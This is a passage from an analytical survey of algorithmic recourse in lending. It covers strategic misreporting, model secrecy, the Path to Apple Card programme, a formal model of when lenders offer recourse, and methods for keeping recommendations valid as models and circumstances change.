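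Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* for decision-makers who learn from one applicant after another. In the usual model, the classifier is public, and someone who can't get accepted by misreporting leaves their features as they are. If the classifier is secret, people rely on what they know of earlier ones, such as the cutoffs that universities published in past years, and may change their features even though it won't help them. The decision-maker then sees the altered profile and has more trouble working out the applicant's true features, so it learns more slowly from its mistakes.

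By their theorem, secrecy can, in the worst case, multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k. γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much weight applicants give to older classifiers. A value of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. k is the largest number of different true profiles that people could disguise as the same one. Both factors assume that the decision-maker follows fixed rules and that applicants know all the earlier classifiers. A bank whose past thresholds were also secret could do better.

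Both results undermine the idea that giving people less information always reduces the harm from misreporting. People who lack good information still try to influence the decision, and their guesses can be harder to anticipate than an informed response. But neither result shows that the bank should send A her recommendation, because both compare a secret classifier with a public one, whereas a recommendation reveals one accepted profile to one person.

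A bank could also choose something between silence and full disclosure. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the decision-maker announces a range of possible classifiers and privately chooses one. In the loan example, the bank could say that the threshold is somewhere between 12 and 14. B would have to tell a larger lie to be sure of acceptance, and might decide it wasn't worth the risk. But A would have to pay off $8,000 instead of $6,000 to be equally sure, so deterring B would also make guaranteed acceptance harder for her.

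### Protecting the model itself

A lender may also withhold recourse to keep its model secret from competitors. Harris, Chen and colleagues note in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* that organisations often keep their assessment rules secret both to prevent gaming and to preserve a competitive advantage.

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) showed that someone can use counterfactual explanations to build a faithful copy of a model, even with relatively few requests. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) found that decision trees, and models that combine many of them, are also vulnerable. An ordinary applicant gets advice only about her own record, so she is unlikely to reconstruct a bank's model alone. The risk is greater if many applicants pool their letters, as Ustun and colleagues warned, or if the bank runs a website that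 answers unlimited questions about invented profiles.

A bank that wants to protect its model would withhold different information from one that fears misreporting. Verifying debts protects the bank from B, so it could safely tell A to pay off $6,000. But a rival could still learn about the model from A's recommendation. A bank concerned about its model would therefore limit the number or precision of its recommendations, even for features it could check perfectly.

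Cofone and Strandburg doubt that secrecy is justified as often as decision-makers suggest. The usual argument for trade secrets is that companies would invest less in new systems if competitors could copy them. This argument is weak when a public agency has developed its own system or has already paid a company to design one. It is stronger for a private lender that spent its own money on a scoring model, but even then the lender could perhaps recover its investment in other ways, such as being first to market.

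They also warn that decision-makers can use gaming and trade secrecy as excuses to hide bias or poor design. New York City has cited both as reasons not to disclose details of the lottery that assigns children to schools. An outsider usually can't tell whether such a reason is genuine, so Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers shouldn't be free to choose what to disclose. In the loan example, the bank can justify not writing to A by saying that B might lie, and A can't know whether B exists.

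## When does it pay a decision-maker to offer recourse?

A lender that can check what applicants have done has less reason to fear misreporting, and may gain by advising some of the people it rejects. Path to Apple Card, a programme for people turned down for Apple's credit card, relies on such checks. Goldman Sachs, which issues the card, reviews participants' credit reports every month, so a participant can't simply claim to have paid off a debt.

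### Path to Apple Card

Apple launched the programme in June 2020. MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program* (2020) reported that rejected applicants would get an email inviting them to join, and that the programme could run for four months. Apple lists the steps that participants may have to complete:

- make all required payments on loans and credit cards on time,
- reduce credit card and personal loan debt to a personal target,
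- settle any overdue balances,
- avoid events such as bankruptcy, foreclosure or a new debt going to collections, any of which ends their participation.

Student loans don't count towards the debt target, so borrowers who may never repay them can still take part. They must, however, bring overdue student loans up to date. Someone who completes the steps gets an invitation to reapply within 14 days. After that, Goldman Sachs may judge the application by its ordinary criteria instead of the programme's.

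Goldman Sachs offers recourse through the programme only to rejected applicants who it decides could meet the requirements for approval by completing the steps. Apple's small print states that completing them "does not guarantee that you will be approved", as quoted in *Path to Apple Card and Apple Card* (2022), a thread on the company's support forum. For example, a fall in income or a rise in monthly payments during the programme can affect the result.

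Apple (2024) reported more than 200,000 approvals, equal to about 1.7% of the card's 12 million users at the time. It didn't publish how many people enrolled or completed the steps, so the success rate can't be calculated. Some of those approved might have paid down their debts and qualified without the programme.

In September 2026, Apple still told rejected applicants on its support pages that they might receive an invitation to Path to Apple Card. The programme's future is less certain, because Goldman Sachs controls its terms and credit policy, and Apple (2026) announced in January that Chase would replace Goldman Sachs as the card's issuer in about two years. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* (2026) reported in November that the bank was still preparing to take over. Apple's published answers about the change don't mention the programme.

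The credit bureau Equifax runs a similar service that isn't tied to one lender's decision. On websites that offer Equifax's *Optimal Path*, a user chooses a target credit score and a period of three to 12 months, then receives monthly tasks such as paying down balances. Equifax (2026) made the service free to American consumers through its app in February. The app's target is a VantageScore, whereas Goldman Sachs uses FICO Score 9 for Apple Card, so someone could complete every task, reach the target and still be refused the card.

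### A model of the lender's choice

Goldman Sachs evidently expects to benefit from advising some rejected applicants. Olckers and Walsh built a mathematical model of when a decision-maker would offer such advice. In the model's September 2026 version, each applicant is either profitable or unprofitable for a lender. Applicants know their own type, but the lender sees only an imperfect score, which it uses to calculate the probability p that an applicant is profitable.

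The lender can accept an applicant, reject her or set a requirement, which is a recommendation with a promise attached. If she completes the requirement, the lender accepts her, and if she doesn't, it rejects her. The lender's expected payoffs are:

- Accept: p × a_H − (1 − p) × a_L
- Reject: 0
- Set requirement r: p × q_H(r) × (a_H + δr) + (1 − p) × q_L(r) × (δr − a_L)

Here a_H is the gain from accepting a profitable applicant and a_L the loss from accepting an unprofitable one. The number r measures how demanding the requirement is, for example how much debt the applicant must repay. Each unit she completes raises her value to the lender by δ, which Olckers and Walsh call the productivity of recourse. The chance of completing the requirement is q_H(r) for a profitable applicant and q_L(r) for an unprofitable one.

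These chances depend on the applicants' own choices. Acceptance is worth v to every applicant. Completing the requirement costs K_H(r) for a profitable applicant and K_L(r) for an unprofitable one, and K_L(r) is at least as high. Each applicant also has a random personal cost, anywhere from zero to a maximum of ε̄, which she learns after getting the offer. She completes the requirement if the total cost is no more than v, so the chance that a profitable applicant does so is

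q_H(r) = (v − K_H(r)) / ε̄

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The formula for unprofitable applicants is the same, with K_L in place of K_H.

Recourse can benefit the lender in two ways. Completing a requirement can make an applicant more valuable. The requirement also works as a test, which economists call screening, because unprofitable applicants are less likely to finish. Path to Apple Card plausibly does both. Paying down a balance improves a person's finances, and several months of punctual payments suggest that she will also pay the next lender on time.

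If completing the requirement did not improve applicants, offering recourse would pay only if unprofitable applicants found the requirement harder than profitable ones did. If both found it equally hard, the lender would gain nothing by offering recourse to a borderline applicant.

### When would a lender offer recourse to everyone?

A lender has no reason to reject anyone outright if either of two conditions holds.

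Offering recourse can pay through compensation, when a requirement improves unprofitable applicants by enough (δr) to cover the loss from accepting them (a_L), and at least some of them find it worth completing. Suppose a lender loses 1.5 on a default, and each $1,000 of debt repaid adds 0.15 to an applicant's value. The lender would have to require applicants to repay at least $10,000, and some unprofitable applicants would have to find that worthwhile.

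In the **screening** case, some requirement r is so hard for unprofitable applicants that none of them completes it (K_L(r) ≥ v). The lender can then safely offer this requirement as recourse to everyone.

Olckers and Walsh prove that at least one of these conditions must hold for the lender to reject nobody outright. The lender loses money by accepting an applicant it knows to be unprofitable. Offering to accept her if she completes a requirement also loses money on average, unless she would then be worth accepting or would never complete it.

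Screening achieves universal recourse only nominally, because the lender offers unprofitable applicants a requirement only when it knows they won't complete it. A requirement that nobody could complete would satisfy the condition. The lender would earn zero from offering it, the same as from a rejection, and by assumption the lender chooses recourse when the two are equal. Olckers and Walsh acknowledge that making every applicant an offer doesn't necessarily give them all a chance of acceptance.

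### Why the middle group gets recourse

If neither condition holds, the lender rejects applicants who are unlikely to be profitable, sets a requirement for those in the middle and accepts those most likely to be profitable. This threshold rule also assumes that a lender who was certain an applicant was profitable would prefer to accept her at once, because she might give up if she had to meet a requirement first.

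Near the bottom of the scale, almost every applicant who completed a requirement would still lose the lender money, so the lender rejects applicants there. When accepting an applicant has an expected payoff of exactly zero, the lender would do just as well to reject her, but it can do better by setting a requirement. Applicants who complete it are at least as likely to be profitable as those who don't, and completing it makes them more valuable. Recourse is therefore the best choice for this applicant and for those within some range above and below her.

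As p rises further, the cost of driving away good customers grows and the benefit of screening out bad ones shrinks, until immediate acceptance becomes more profitable than offering recourse. Olckers and Walsh prove that it stays more profitable for all higher values of p. For any fixed requirement, the lender's payoff is a straight line in p. The payoff from the best requirement is the highest of these lines at each p, so it can only bend upwards. Subtracting the payoff from acceptance, which is also a straight line, leaves a curve that still bends only upwards. This difference is positive at the borderline and no greater than zero when p is 1, so once it reaches zero it can't become positive again.

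If the extra assumption fails, the lender accepts no one immediately. Everyone above the lower cutoff must complete a requirement, even applicants who are certain to be profitable, because the lender gains so much from the improvement.

### A worked example

Olckers and Walsh illustrate the rule with an example in which the lender gains 1 from a profitable applicant and loses 1.5 on an unprofitable one. Let p be the probability that an applicant is profitable. Without recourse, the lender accepts the applicant if p − 1.5 × (1 − p) is at least zero, so p must be at least 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

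Suppose a lender can require applicants to repay any amount of debt from $500 to $2,800. Acceptance is worth 5 to an applicant. Each $1,000 of debt costs a profitable applicant 1 to repay and an unprofitable one 1.2, and personal costs range from 0 to 10. Repaying $1,000 makes either type worth 0.15 more to the lender. Neither condition for universal recourse holds. The hardest requirement adds only 2.8 × 0.15 = 0.42 to an applicant's value, far less than the loss of 1.5, and it costs an unprofitable applicant 2.8 × 1.2 = 3.36, less than the 5 that acceptance is worth.

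For the least promising applicants who get an offer, the lender chooses the hardest requirement. Their chances of completing it are

- profitable: (5 − 2.8) / 10 = 0.22
- unprofitable: (5 − 3.36) / 10 = 0.164

A profitable applicant who completes it is worth 1 + 0.42 = 1.42 to the lender, and an unprofitable one is worth 0.42 − 1.5 = −1.08. The offer breaks even when

p × 0.22 × 1.42 = (1 − p) × 0.164 × 1.08

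The left side is 0.3124p and the right side is about 0.1771 × (1 − p), so they are equal when p = 0.1771/0.4895, or about 0.362. If p is lower than this, the lender rejects the applicant.

Most of the fall from 0.6 to 0.362 comes from improvement, the value that completing the requirement adds to an applicant. The decision-maker would start offering recourse at 0.528 if completing the requirement added no value, and at 0.432 if it added value but was equally hard for both types.

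At a probability of 0.661, immediate acceptance and the best requirement are both worth about 0.153. Above that probability, the lender accepts immediately. The table applies the formulas to four applicants.

| Probability of being profitable | Lender's payoff from accepting | Payoff from best requirement | Lender's choice | Chance of acceptance without recourse | Chance with recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
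| 0.30 | −0.750 | −0.030 | Reject | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.068 | Repay $2,800 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.63 | 0.075 | 0.133 | Repay about $2,440 | 100% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.265 | Accept | 100% | 100% |

The decision-maker sets a stricter requirement for the less promising applicant, because deterring unprofitable people matters more when they make up more of the applicants with her score.

### Who gains and who loses?

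Applicants between 0.362 and 0.6 gain, since the lender would otherwise reject them and they can ignore the offer if it isn't worth the effort. Applicants between 0.6 and 0.661 lose, because a lender that can offer recourse makes them repay debt first instead of accepting them at once. Olckers and Walsh treat this harm as their main result, and it is easy to miss when studying only people a model has rejected.

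The group that loses is narrower than the group that gains, but each of its members loses much more than a member of the other group gains. The applicant at 0.63 was guaranteed acceptance, worth 5. Under her requirement, she has a 24% chance of acceptance, worth about 0.29 on average after costs. The applicant at 0.5 gains about 0.19. If applicants were spread evenly along the scale, the total loss would be more than six times the total gain.

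These amounts depend heavily on the numbers in the example. The average personal cost is 5, which equals the value of acceptance, so about half of all applicants would give up even if the requirement were close to nothing. If the maximum personal cost were 5 instead of 10, the applicant at 0.63 would have a 48% chance of completing her requirement. But the lender would then set requirements for everyone up to a probability of about 0.883, so many more people would lose their immediate acceptance. Making recourse easier to complete can therefore make a lender more willing to impose it on good applicants.

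The losses also include those of people who would not have repaid. Among applicants at 0.63, 37% are unprofitable, and the model assigns a loan a value of 5 for them too. Someone who would default and damage her credit record may be better off without the loan. The 63% who are profitable still lose, because most of them don't complete the requirement and the rest have to complete it to get a loan they would otherwise have got without it.

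The cutoffs also depend on how much a default costs. If a default loses the lender three times what it earns from a profitable applicant, the lender without recourse accepts applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.75. With recourse, it sets requirements for applicants whose probability is between about 0.575 and 0.791. A lender with more to lose from defaults therefore starts offering recourse at a higher probability, so more applicants get neither a loan nor recourse.

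### More productive recourse can be stricter

If recourse improved applicants more, some would benefit but others would be worse off. Suppose that better financial advice raised the value of each $1,000 repaid from 0.15 to 0.2. The lender would then set requirements for applicants between 0.310 and 0.677, instead of between 0.362 and 0.661. More rejected applicants would get an offer, but some who used to be accepted immediately would have to meet a requirement first.

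The requirements would change too. For an applicant at 0.6, the required repayment would fall from about $2,690 to $2,590, while for an applicant at 0.65 it would rise from about $2,270 to $2,290. These small changes go in opposite directions because the lender is balancing improvement against its effect on who completes the requirement.

A requirement of around $2,300 would produce the most total improvement from applicants at either level. If the lender asked for less, each person would improve less, and if it asked for more, too many would give up. The lender asks for more than this at a probability of 0.6, to deter unprofitable applicants, and less at 0.65, to avoid losing profitable ones. The switch from asking for more to asking for less comes at a probability of about 0.643. When improvement becomes more valuable, the lender moves both requirements closer to $2,300, so applicants above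 that probability who already had a requirement end up with a harder one.

The lender gets the whole benefit of the higher productivity in this model. Acceptance is still worth 5 to the applicant, and repaying a given amount of debt costs her the same as before. A real borrower would also save interest by repaying her debts, so the model probably understates what she gains from following the advice.

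### Testing the model's assumptions

Path to Apple Card fits the threshold rule in one respect, since Goldman Sachs invites only applicants it thinks could later qualify. But a bank that just wanted to avoid giving advice that couldn't help would do the same. A better test would be whether Goldman Sachs, once it could invite people to the programme, started rejecting some it would previously have accepted. Apple's approval figure can't show this, because it doesn't separate those people from the ones the bank would have rejected anyway.

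The model treats every applicant as either profitable or unprofitable, and completing a requirement never changes her type. If an unprofitable applicant pays off her debts, the decision-maker loses less by lending to her, but profits only if the improvement outweighs the whole loss. In practice, someone with $14,000 of debt may be likely to default because of her monthly payments, but likely to repay a new loan once she has cleared most of that debt. Chen and colleagues' model allows for such a change, while the productivity term in the 2026 version of Olckers and Walsh's model does so only partly.

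The model also assumes that a rejected applicant can do nothing without an offer of recourse. But Apple lets people reapply at any time, and an applicant can often guess that paying off debt would help. An offer is therefore worth less to her than the model implies, unless it comes with easier criteria or includes information she couldn't have guessed.

Better predictions could also reduce the number of people a lender advises, even if its attitude to recourse stays the same. In the first version of their paper, Olckers and Walsh applied a simpler rule to 250 loan applicants from the German credit data, offering recourse to those with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6. As they made the predictions more certain, more of the probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and the number of applicants offered recourse fell from 94 to 59 and then to 31. Better predictions would also mean that fewer good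 applicants face an unnecessary requirement.

The 2026 model has only one decision-maker, although an applicant who doesn't like one bank's requirement can often go to another bank. The first version included a contest between two decision-makers, in which an applicant accepted by one and given a requirement by the other chose immediate acceptance. Suppose that half of profitable applicants and a fifth of unprofitable ones would get through the recourse process, and that gains and losses are equal. A lone decision-maker would then immediately accept only applicants whose probability of being profitable is above about 0.62. With a competitor, it would do better to accept everyone above about 0.55, whether the competitor accepted the same applicants or offered them recourse. The competitor would have no reason to reject them, because they are profitable on average. Competition would therefore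 protect some of the people whom recourse harms. Olckers and Walsh left this analysis out of the 2026 version, which describes the effect of competition as an open question. The earlier result doesn't settle that question, because the new model lets each lender choose how demanding to be.

### The promise to accept those who finish

Olckers and Walsh model a lender that offers recourse only when it expects to profit, so they don't assume that recourse is always provided. They still assume that the lender honours its offers. Before seeing an applicant's score, it commits to accepting everyone who completes a requirement and rejecting everyone who doesn't.

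The lender would have no reason to break its promise to applicants who finish, because it offers a requirement only if the people who complete it are worth accepting on average. At the bottom of the range, though, the lender only breaks even. An applicant who starts at 0.362 and repays her $2,800 still has only about a 43% chance of being profitable, but her improvement makes up for the risk. If the expected loss from a default rose from 1.5 to 1.6 while she was paying off her debt, the lender would do better to refuse her.

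Rejecting applicants who don't complete the requirement is harder to justify from the lender's point of view. Just below the upper cutoff of 0.661, about 65% of these applicants are still profitable, which is more than the 60% the lender needs to break even. Once they have turned down the offer, the lender would gain by accepting them anyway. If applicants expected this, they would have little reason to repay anything, and the requirement would stop working. The lender must therefore be able to commit in advance to rejecting applicants it would later prefer to accept.

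Path to Apple Card has no such binding rule on either side. People who don't finish the steps can still reapply and may be approved. Goldman Sachs can still refuse people who made the effort to finish them when they reapply.

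## Will a completed action be honoured if the model or the world has changed?

An applicant who completes a recommended action may return to a different model, and this is more likely the longer the action takes. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) points out that raising a credit score by 50 points can take months or longer. A recommended degree takes years. *ElliCE* (2026) notes that banks regularly retrain their risk models.

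Suppose the applicant who owes $14,000 pays off $500 a month. After a year she has repaid the recommended $6,000 and scores exactly 12. If the bank has since raised its threshold to 13, it will refuse her again, although she is only two monthly payments short. She would miss even the old threshold of 12 if a retrained model multiplied income by 0.48 instead of 0.5, because her score would be 19.2 − 8 = 11.2. The recommendation that requires the least effort usually brings an applicant exactly to the threshold, so even a small change against her can lead to another refusal.

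If the bank's letter said "pay off $6,000 within a year and we will approve you", the second refusal breaks a promise. If the letter said that the current model would have accepted her with debts of $8,000, the statement was true but is now out of date. If the bank already planned to raise its threshold when it wrote, the letter was misleading even though its figures were correct. She has spent the same $6,000 in each case, but the bank has a reason to approve her anyway if it broke a promise, and a reason to write better letters if its advice went out of date. Most research on validity over time is about outdated advice.

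### Retrained models

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju made the first attempt to measure the problem in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020). They trained one model on an original set of records and a second on later records, records from another place, or a corrected version of the original records, then counted how many of the first model's recommendations the second would reject. With bail records, both models were highly accurate on both the older and the newer data, yet the second still rejected a significant number of the recommended profiles. A bank therefore can't assume that its old advice still works because its new model is about as accurate as the old one. Rawal and colleagues also proved a trade-off between making a recommendation easy to follow and making it likely to remain valid after an update.

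A year later, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), proposed the first method for computing recommendations that survive such updates. Researchers call this robust recourse. The method, ROAR, prepares for the worst model the bank might plausibly adopt:

min over x′, max over δ: loss(f_{w+δ}(x′)) + λ × c(x′, x)

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ is the recommended profile, and w is the model's current weights. The change to those weights, δ, can be anything within set limits. The loss penalises falling short of approval, c is the cost to the applicant, and λ sets how much that cost counts. The program finds the change in weights that would most damage its current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

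In the loan example, suppose the bank expects the weight on income to stay between 0.45 and 0.55, the weight on debt between 0.9 and 1.1, and the threshold between 11 and 13. The worst combination for the applicant is

0.45 × 40 − 1.1 × debt ≥ 13

She would have to repay about $9,450 instead of $6,000, reducing her debt to about $4,550. If the weight on income could fall as low as 0.3, she could score only 12 even with no debt, so no repayment would be safe. Requiring robustness can therefore leave an applicant without a recommendation even though one exists under the current model.

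Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju tested ROAR on three real datasets, each with a different reason for updating the model. The table compares ROAR with Ustun and colleagues' method on a linear model. Cost is the total change across all features, measured in comparable units.

| Reason for the update | Still valid, ordinary method | Cost | Still valid, ROAR | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records, after corrections | 53% | 0.85 | 94% | 3.13 |
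| Small-business loans in California, from a later period | 16% | 1.50 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Portuguese pupils, from a second school | 43% | 5.29 | 67% | 10.88 |

ROAR's gain in validity is large, but the cost at least doubled in these tests and nearly quadrupled on the German data. The paper nonetheless describes ROAR as achieving its robustness without substantially increasing costs. When Ahmed and colleagues re-ran ROAR for their comparison, they generally got similar validity figures but often different cost figures, so the increase in cost is less certain than the gain in validity.

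Preparing for the worst is wasteful if the bank has a good idea of what its next model will look like. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024, revised in 2026), therefore add a prediction of the future model, which may be wrong. Their method minimises

β × R + (1 − β) × C

R is how much worse a recommendation does in its worst case, across the possible models, than the recommendation with the best worst case. C is how much worse it does under the predicted model than the best recommendation for that model. Both include the cost of following the recommendation as well as any shortfall. A bank that plans to raise its threshold to 13 and keep its weights would recommend repaying $7,000 if it trusted its plan completely (β = 0), and $9,450 if it ignored the plan (β = 1).

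In the experiments, giving up a little protection against the worst case often made the recommendation much better when the prediction was right. But when the method relied entirely on the prediction, its results worsened sharply as the prediction became less accurate. The effort required of the applicant could also rise steeply as validity approached 100%. Kayastha and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds the best worst-case recommendation for linear and closely related models, which ROAR can miss. They suggest that a prediction could come from knowing whether a lender will tighten or loosen its policy. The bank often has this information, but the applicant does not.

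### What a guarantee covers

Later methods come with formal guarantees. *ElliCE* approximates the set of models about as accurate as the current one and guarantees validity for every model in that approximation. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a bound for model changes of a given size. But each guarantee covers only the changes it describes, and a bank may change its model in other ways.

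*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against eight kinds of change, including small random changes to the model's internal numbers, retraining on a fresh sample of the data, and switching to a network of a different size. The small changes altered 0.95% of the model's decisions on average, while retraining on a fresh sample altered 4.9%. One of the methods, APΔS, has a guarantee that covers only small changes. On one medical dataset, 94% of its recommendations survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining on the same data from a different random starting point.

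That dataset describes breast tumours, which nobody can change by following advice. APΔS did much better on home equity credit data, where 94.7% of its recommendations remained valid across all eight kinds of change. Another method, RobX, achieved at least 99.4% on every dataset, but in its stricter setting it also recommended the profiles farthest from the applicants' own. A bank could repeat this test with its own past models before choosing a method, since it knows how it usually updates them.

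### Can the bank share the burden?

Robust recourse requires more of the applicant so that the bank can remain free to change its model. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju considered two alternatives, in which the bank would either approve everyone who had completed an earlier recommendation, whatever the new model predicted, or train the new model to accept them. They rejected both because banks might lose huge sums by lending to people who are no longer good risks, or by using a less accurate model.

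This objection is serious if the economy has changed a great deal, but less so if an applicant misses a new threshold by one point. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1, a default costs it 1, and the new threshold is where the bank breaks even. If the applicant has a 48% chance of repaying, approving her costs the bank 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 on average.

Ganesh and colleagues show that the second alternative doesn't have to make the model much less accurate. Many different models are often about equally accurate on the same data, so the bank can train several and use the one that accepts the most people who followed its advice. If a recommendation has a probability p of surviving under a model chosen at random, the probability that at least one of k such models accepts it is

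1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6 and five models, this probability is 99%. But the formula applies to one applicant and treats the models as independent draws. A bank has to use the same model for everyone, and a model that accepts one returning applicant may reject another. In tests on 36 datasets, choosing among ten models increased the share of recommendations that stayed valid, and choosing among 100 increased it further. The gains were largest where about half the recommendations would have stayed valid anyway, and small where almost none would have.

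Ganesh and colleagues also found that robust methods push people towards profiles that are common among those already approved, which often reflect the majority's habits. On most datasets, the gap in burden between social groups grew as recommendations became more robust. Asking the bank to search for a suitable model reduces the need for such demanding recommendations.

### A changing world

Even if the bank never changes its model, the applicant's figures may change while she carries out the recommendation. Suppose rising rents add $100 a month to her debt. After a year of paying off $500 a month, she owes $14,000 − $6,000 + $1,200 = $9,200 and scores only 10.8. To qualify within a year, she would have had to repay $7,200.

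In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2025) study this problem with a structural causal model in which each feature can depend on earlier values and on chance. They look for the easiest action that leads to acceptance at a chosen future date, instead of today. They prove that a recommendation based on average effects for people like the applicant stays optimal if the world is stationary, meaning that averages and variability don't change over time. If there is a trend, such as inflation, the best action may depend on when the applicant finishes it.

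A safety margin only partly solves the problem. Robust causal methods look for an action that would work for every profile within a set distance of the applicant's. De Toni and colleagues prove that, however large that distance is, some trend will eventually make the action fail. In the example, an extra $1,000 of repayment covers ten months of rising rents, but not twelve. Other trends, such as rising wages, could make the applicant's task easier.

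To compute a recommendation that is exactly right for one person, the bank would also have to know how chance events will affect her before she reapplies. De Toni and colleagues prove that this is possible only if nothing in the process is random, so a bank can at best estimate the effect.

They also argue that asking for new advice when she returns won't solve an applicant's problem, because following it would take more time and the world could change again. This is convincing for a degree that turns out to be worth less than expected, but too pessimistic about debt. The applicant who repays $500 a month while rents add $100 still reduces her debt by $400 a month. She will reach a debt of $8,000 after 15 months instead of 12, and she could learn this from a new letter after the first year.

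The simulations tested three kinds of method, two causal and one non-causal, all with safety margins. They used two invented datasets and three based on census incomes, criminal defendants and loans, with trends of different strengths. Recommendations from all three could stop working over time. A method that used a forecast of the trend produced more durable recommendations. However, it can only be as good as the forecast, and the experiments didn't follow real applicants.

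### Circumstances that the bank cannot see

An applicant can do everything the bank recommends and still be unlucky. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim argue in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that earlier causal methods wrongly treat a person's hidden circumstances as fixed. To work out how extra income would affect an applicant's debt, the earlier method calculated u, which stood for everything else affecting that debt, and left it unchanged.

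Their example is a student who fails an exam and gets advice to attend office hours before taking it again. The score is

score = attendance + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Attendance is 1 for students who go to office hours and 0 for those who don't. The other three quantities, ability, stress and sleep, are hidden, average zero across all students and have the same spread. The pass mark is 1. A student who scores 0 without attending would score exactly 1 with attendance if nothing else changed, so an earlier method would predict that the student is certain to pass. But only ability carries over to the second exam. Stress and sleep will be different, for better or worse, so the student's chance of passing is 50%.

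Uncertainty can also help a student. One who scored −1 would still fail if only attendance changed, but has about a 36% chance of passing when stress and sleep can vary. The paper also shows that students with the same score can have different chances of passing. If the student who scored 0 had an ability of 1, the chance would be about 92% by the formula above. (The paper gives 76%, because it counts ability once instead of twice.) Since the university can't see ability, 50% is the best estimate it can give.

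To estimate such chances from ordinary records, Plečko and colleagues need a condition they call post-recourse stability. Features that the action doesn't affect must stay as they were. For the features it does affect, lasting hidden traits must stay the same, and temporary ones must vary as they did before. The condition fails if students sleep less and worry more before a second attempt. In the example, the chance of passing falls from 50% to about 14% when average stress is one unit higher and average sleep is one unit lower.

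Even when the condition holds, ordinary records can't show how closely a person's hidden circumstances at the second application resemble those at the first. The bank can calculate the probability of acceptance under several assumptions about this and see how much it changes. Plečko and colleagues did this with data on 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. For some of those refused, they simulated the effect of raising the share of accounts never paid late to 85% and cutting credit card balances to 20% of the limit. The less closely the hidden circumstances were assumed to match, the more the predicted results varied.

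A bank could replace the assumption with evidence by keeping records of the same people before and after they follow its advice. The paper gives methods for learning from such records, including when post-recourse stability fails. It tests them only on simulated follow-up data, so their value in real lending is still unproven. A programme that checks participants' credit reports every month, as Path to Apple Card does, would collect much of the data these methods require.

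### Recommendations that change the next model

Advice can also change the model in a way that makes the advice invalid. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software jobs. The model favours applicants who have a master's degree or often publish code on the website GitHub. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many may use tools that publish trivial changes automatically. Activity then stops being a sign of skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the company rejects the people who followed its advice. This can happen even when interview places are unlimited, so it differs from competition for limited places, which can raise the threshold even if the features remain equally informative.

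König and colleagues call recourse performatively valid if the best model trained on data from before and after people act still accepts every profile that the old model accepted. This must hold however many of the records come from people who followed a recommendation. Provided there are no hidden common causes, they prove that validity can fail for only two reasons:

- The recommended action changes an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of a cause, such as training.
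- The original decision or the recommendation depends on an effect, even if the action changes only a cause.

The second reason is that people who act on recourse can change the data used to retrain the model. In the paper's example, half of applicants have a degree. All of these applicants are active on GitHub and 55% are qualified, so the model accepts them. Applicants without a degree are active only if they are qualified, and the model rejects those who are inactive. If these rejected applicants then get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, because they are the people who worked least well independently. If they make up a fifth of the new training data, only about 43% of people with a degree and GitHub activity are qualified, so the retrained model rejects everyone with that profile, including people who had a degree from the start.

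Recourse stays valid if it avoids actions on effects and either of two further conditions holds. The first is that the hidden influences on a person's qualification and on its effects are drawn afresh before the second application, as with a patient's mood from day to day. The second is that these influences stay the same and the features reveal the same information about them before and after the action. Many common equations satisfy the second condition, including those in which each feature is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term.

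König and colleagues compared three approaches in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and standard causal recourse recommended changing the effects of being qualified, while improvement-focused recourse recommended only changes that make people better qualified. After the models were retrained on data that included people who had acted, the acceptance rate in the admissions setting fell by nearly 80% for the first two approaches. The rate for improvement-focused recourse didn't change in any setting.

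König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes in their experiment, which put the standard methods at a disadvantage. The experiment shows what happens when a method recommends changing an effect, but not how often that would happen in practice. A small recourse programme may have little influence on the next model. In the degree example, the model would keep accepting people with degrees until those who had followed the advice made up about 7% of the data.

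A lender's advice to pay off debt should stay valid longer than advice to open extra accounts, because debt itself affects repayment. But low debt may also be a sign of careful habits, which paying off one balance doesn't create. If so, a retrained model could give low debt less weight as more people follow the advice.

### What could the bank truthfully tell her?

A bank can give the applicant a probability, an expiry date or a margin of safety, but it can't honestly promise that repaying $6,000 will always be enough. Suppose it estimates from past decisions that in a year's time there is a 75% chance that the threshold will be no higher than 12, a 20% chance that it will be 13 and a 5% chance that it will be 14. If nothing else changes, repaying $6,000 gives her a 75% chance of approval, $7,000 gives her 95%, and $8,000 covers all three cases. She can then decide whether the last $1,000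 is worth an extra five percentage points. The bank could get a better estimate by tracking earlier applicants who completed their recommendations and counting how many it approved, though this still assumes that next year will resemble previous years.

With an expiry date, she would know how long the bank will judge her by today's model and threshold. The date needs to allow enough time for the repayments. At $500 a month she needs a year, so a six-month date would help only someone able to repay $1,000 a month. The date covers only what the bank controls, so the bank would have to state in her letter that a lower income or new debts could still lead to a refusal.

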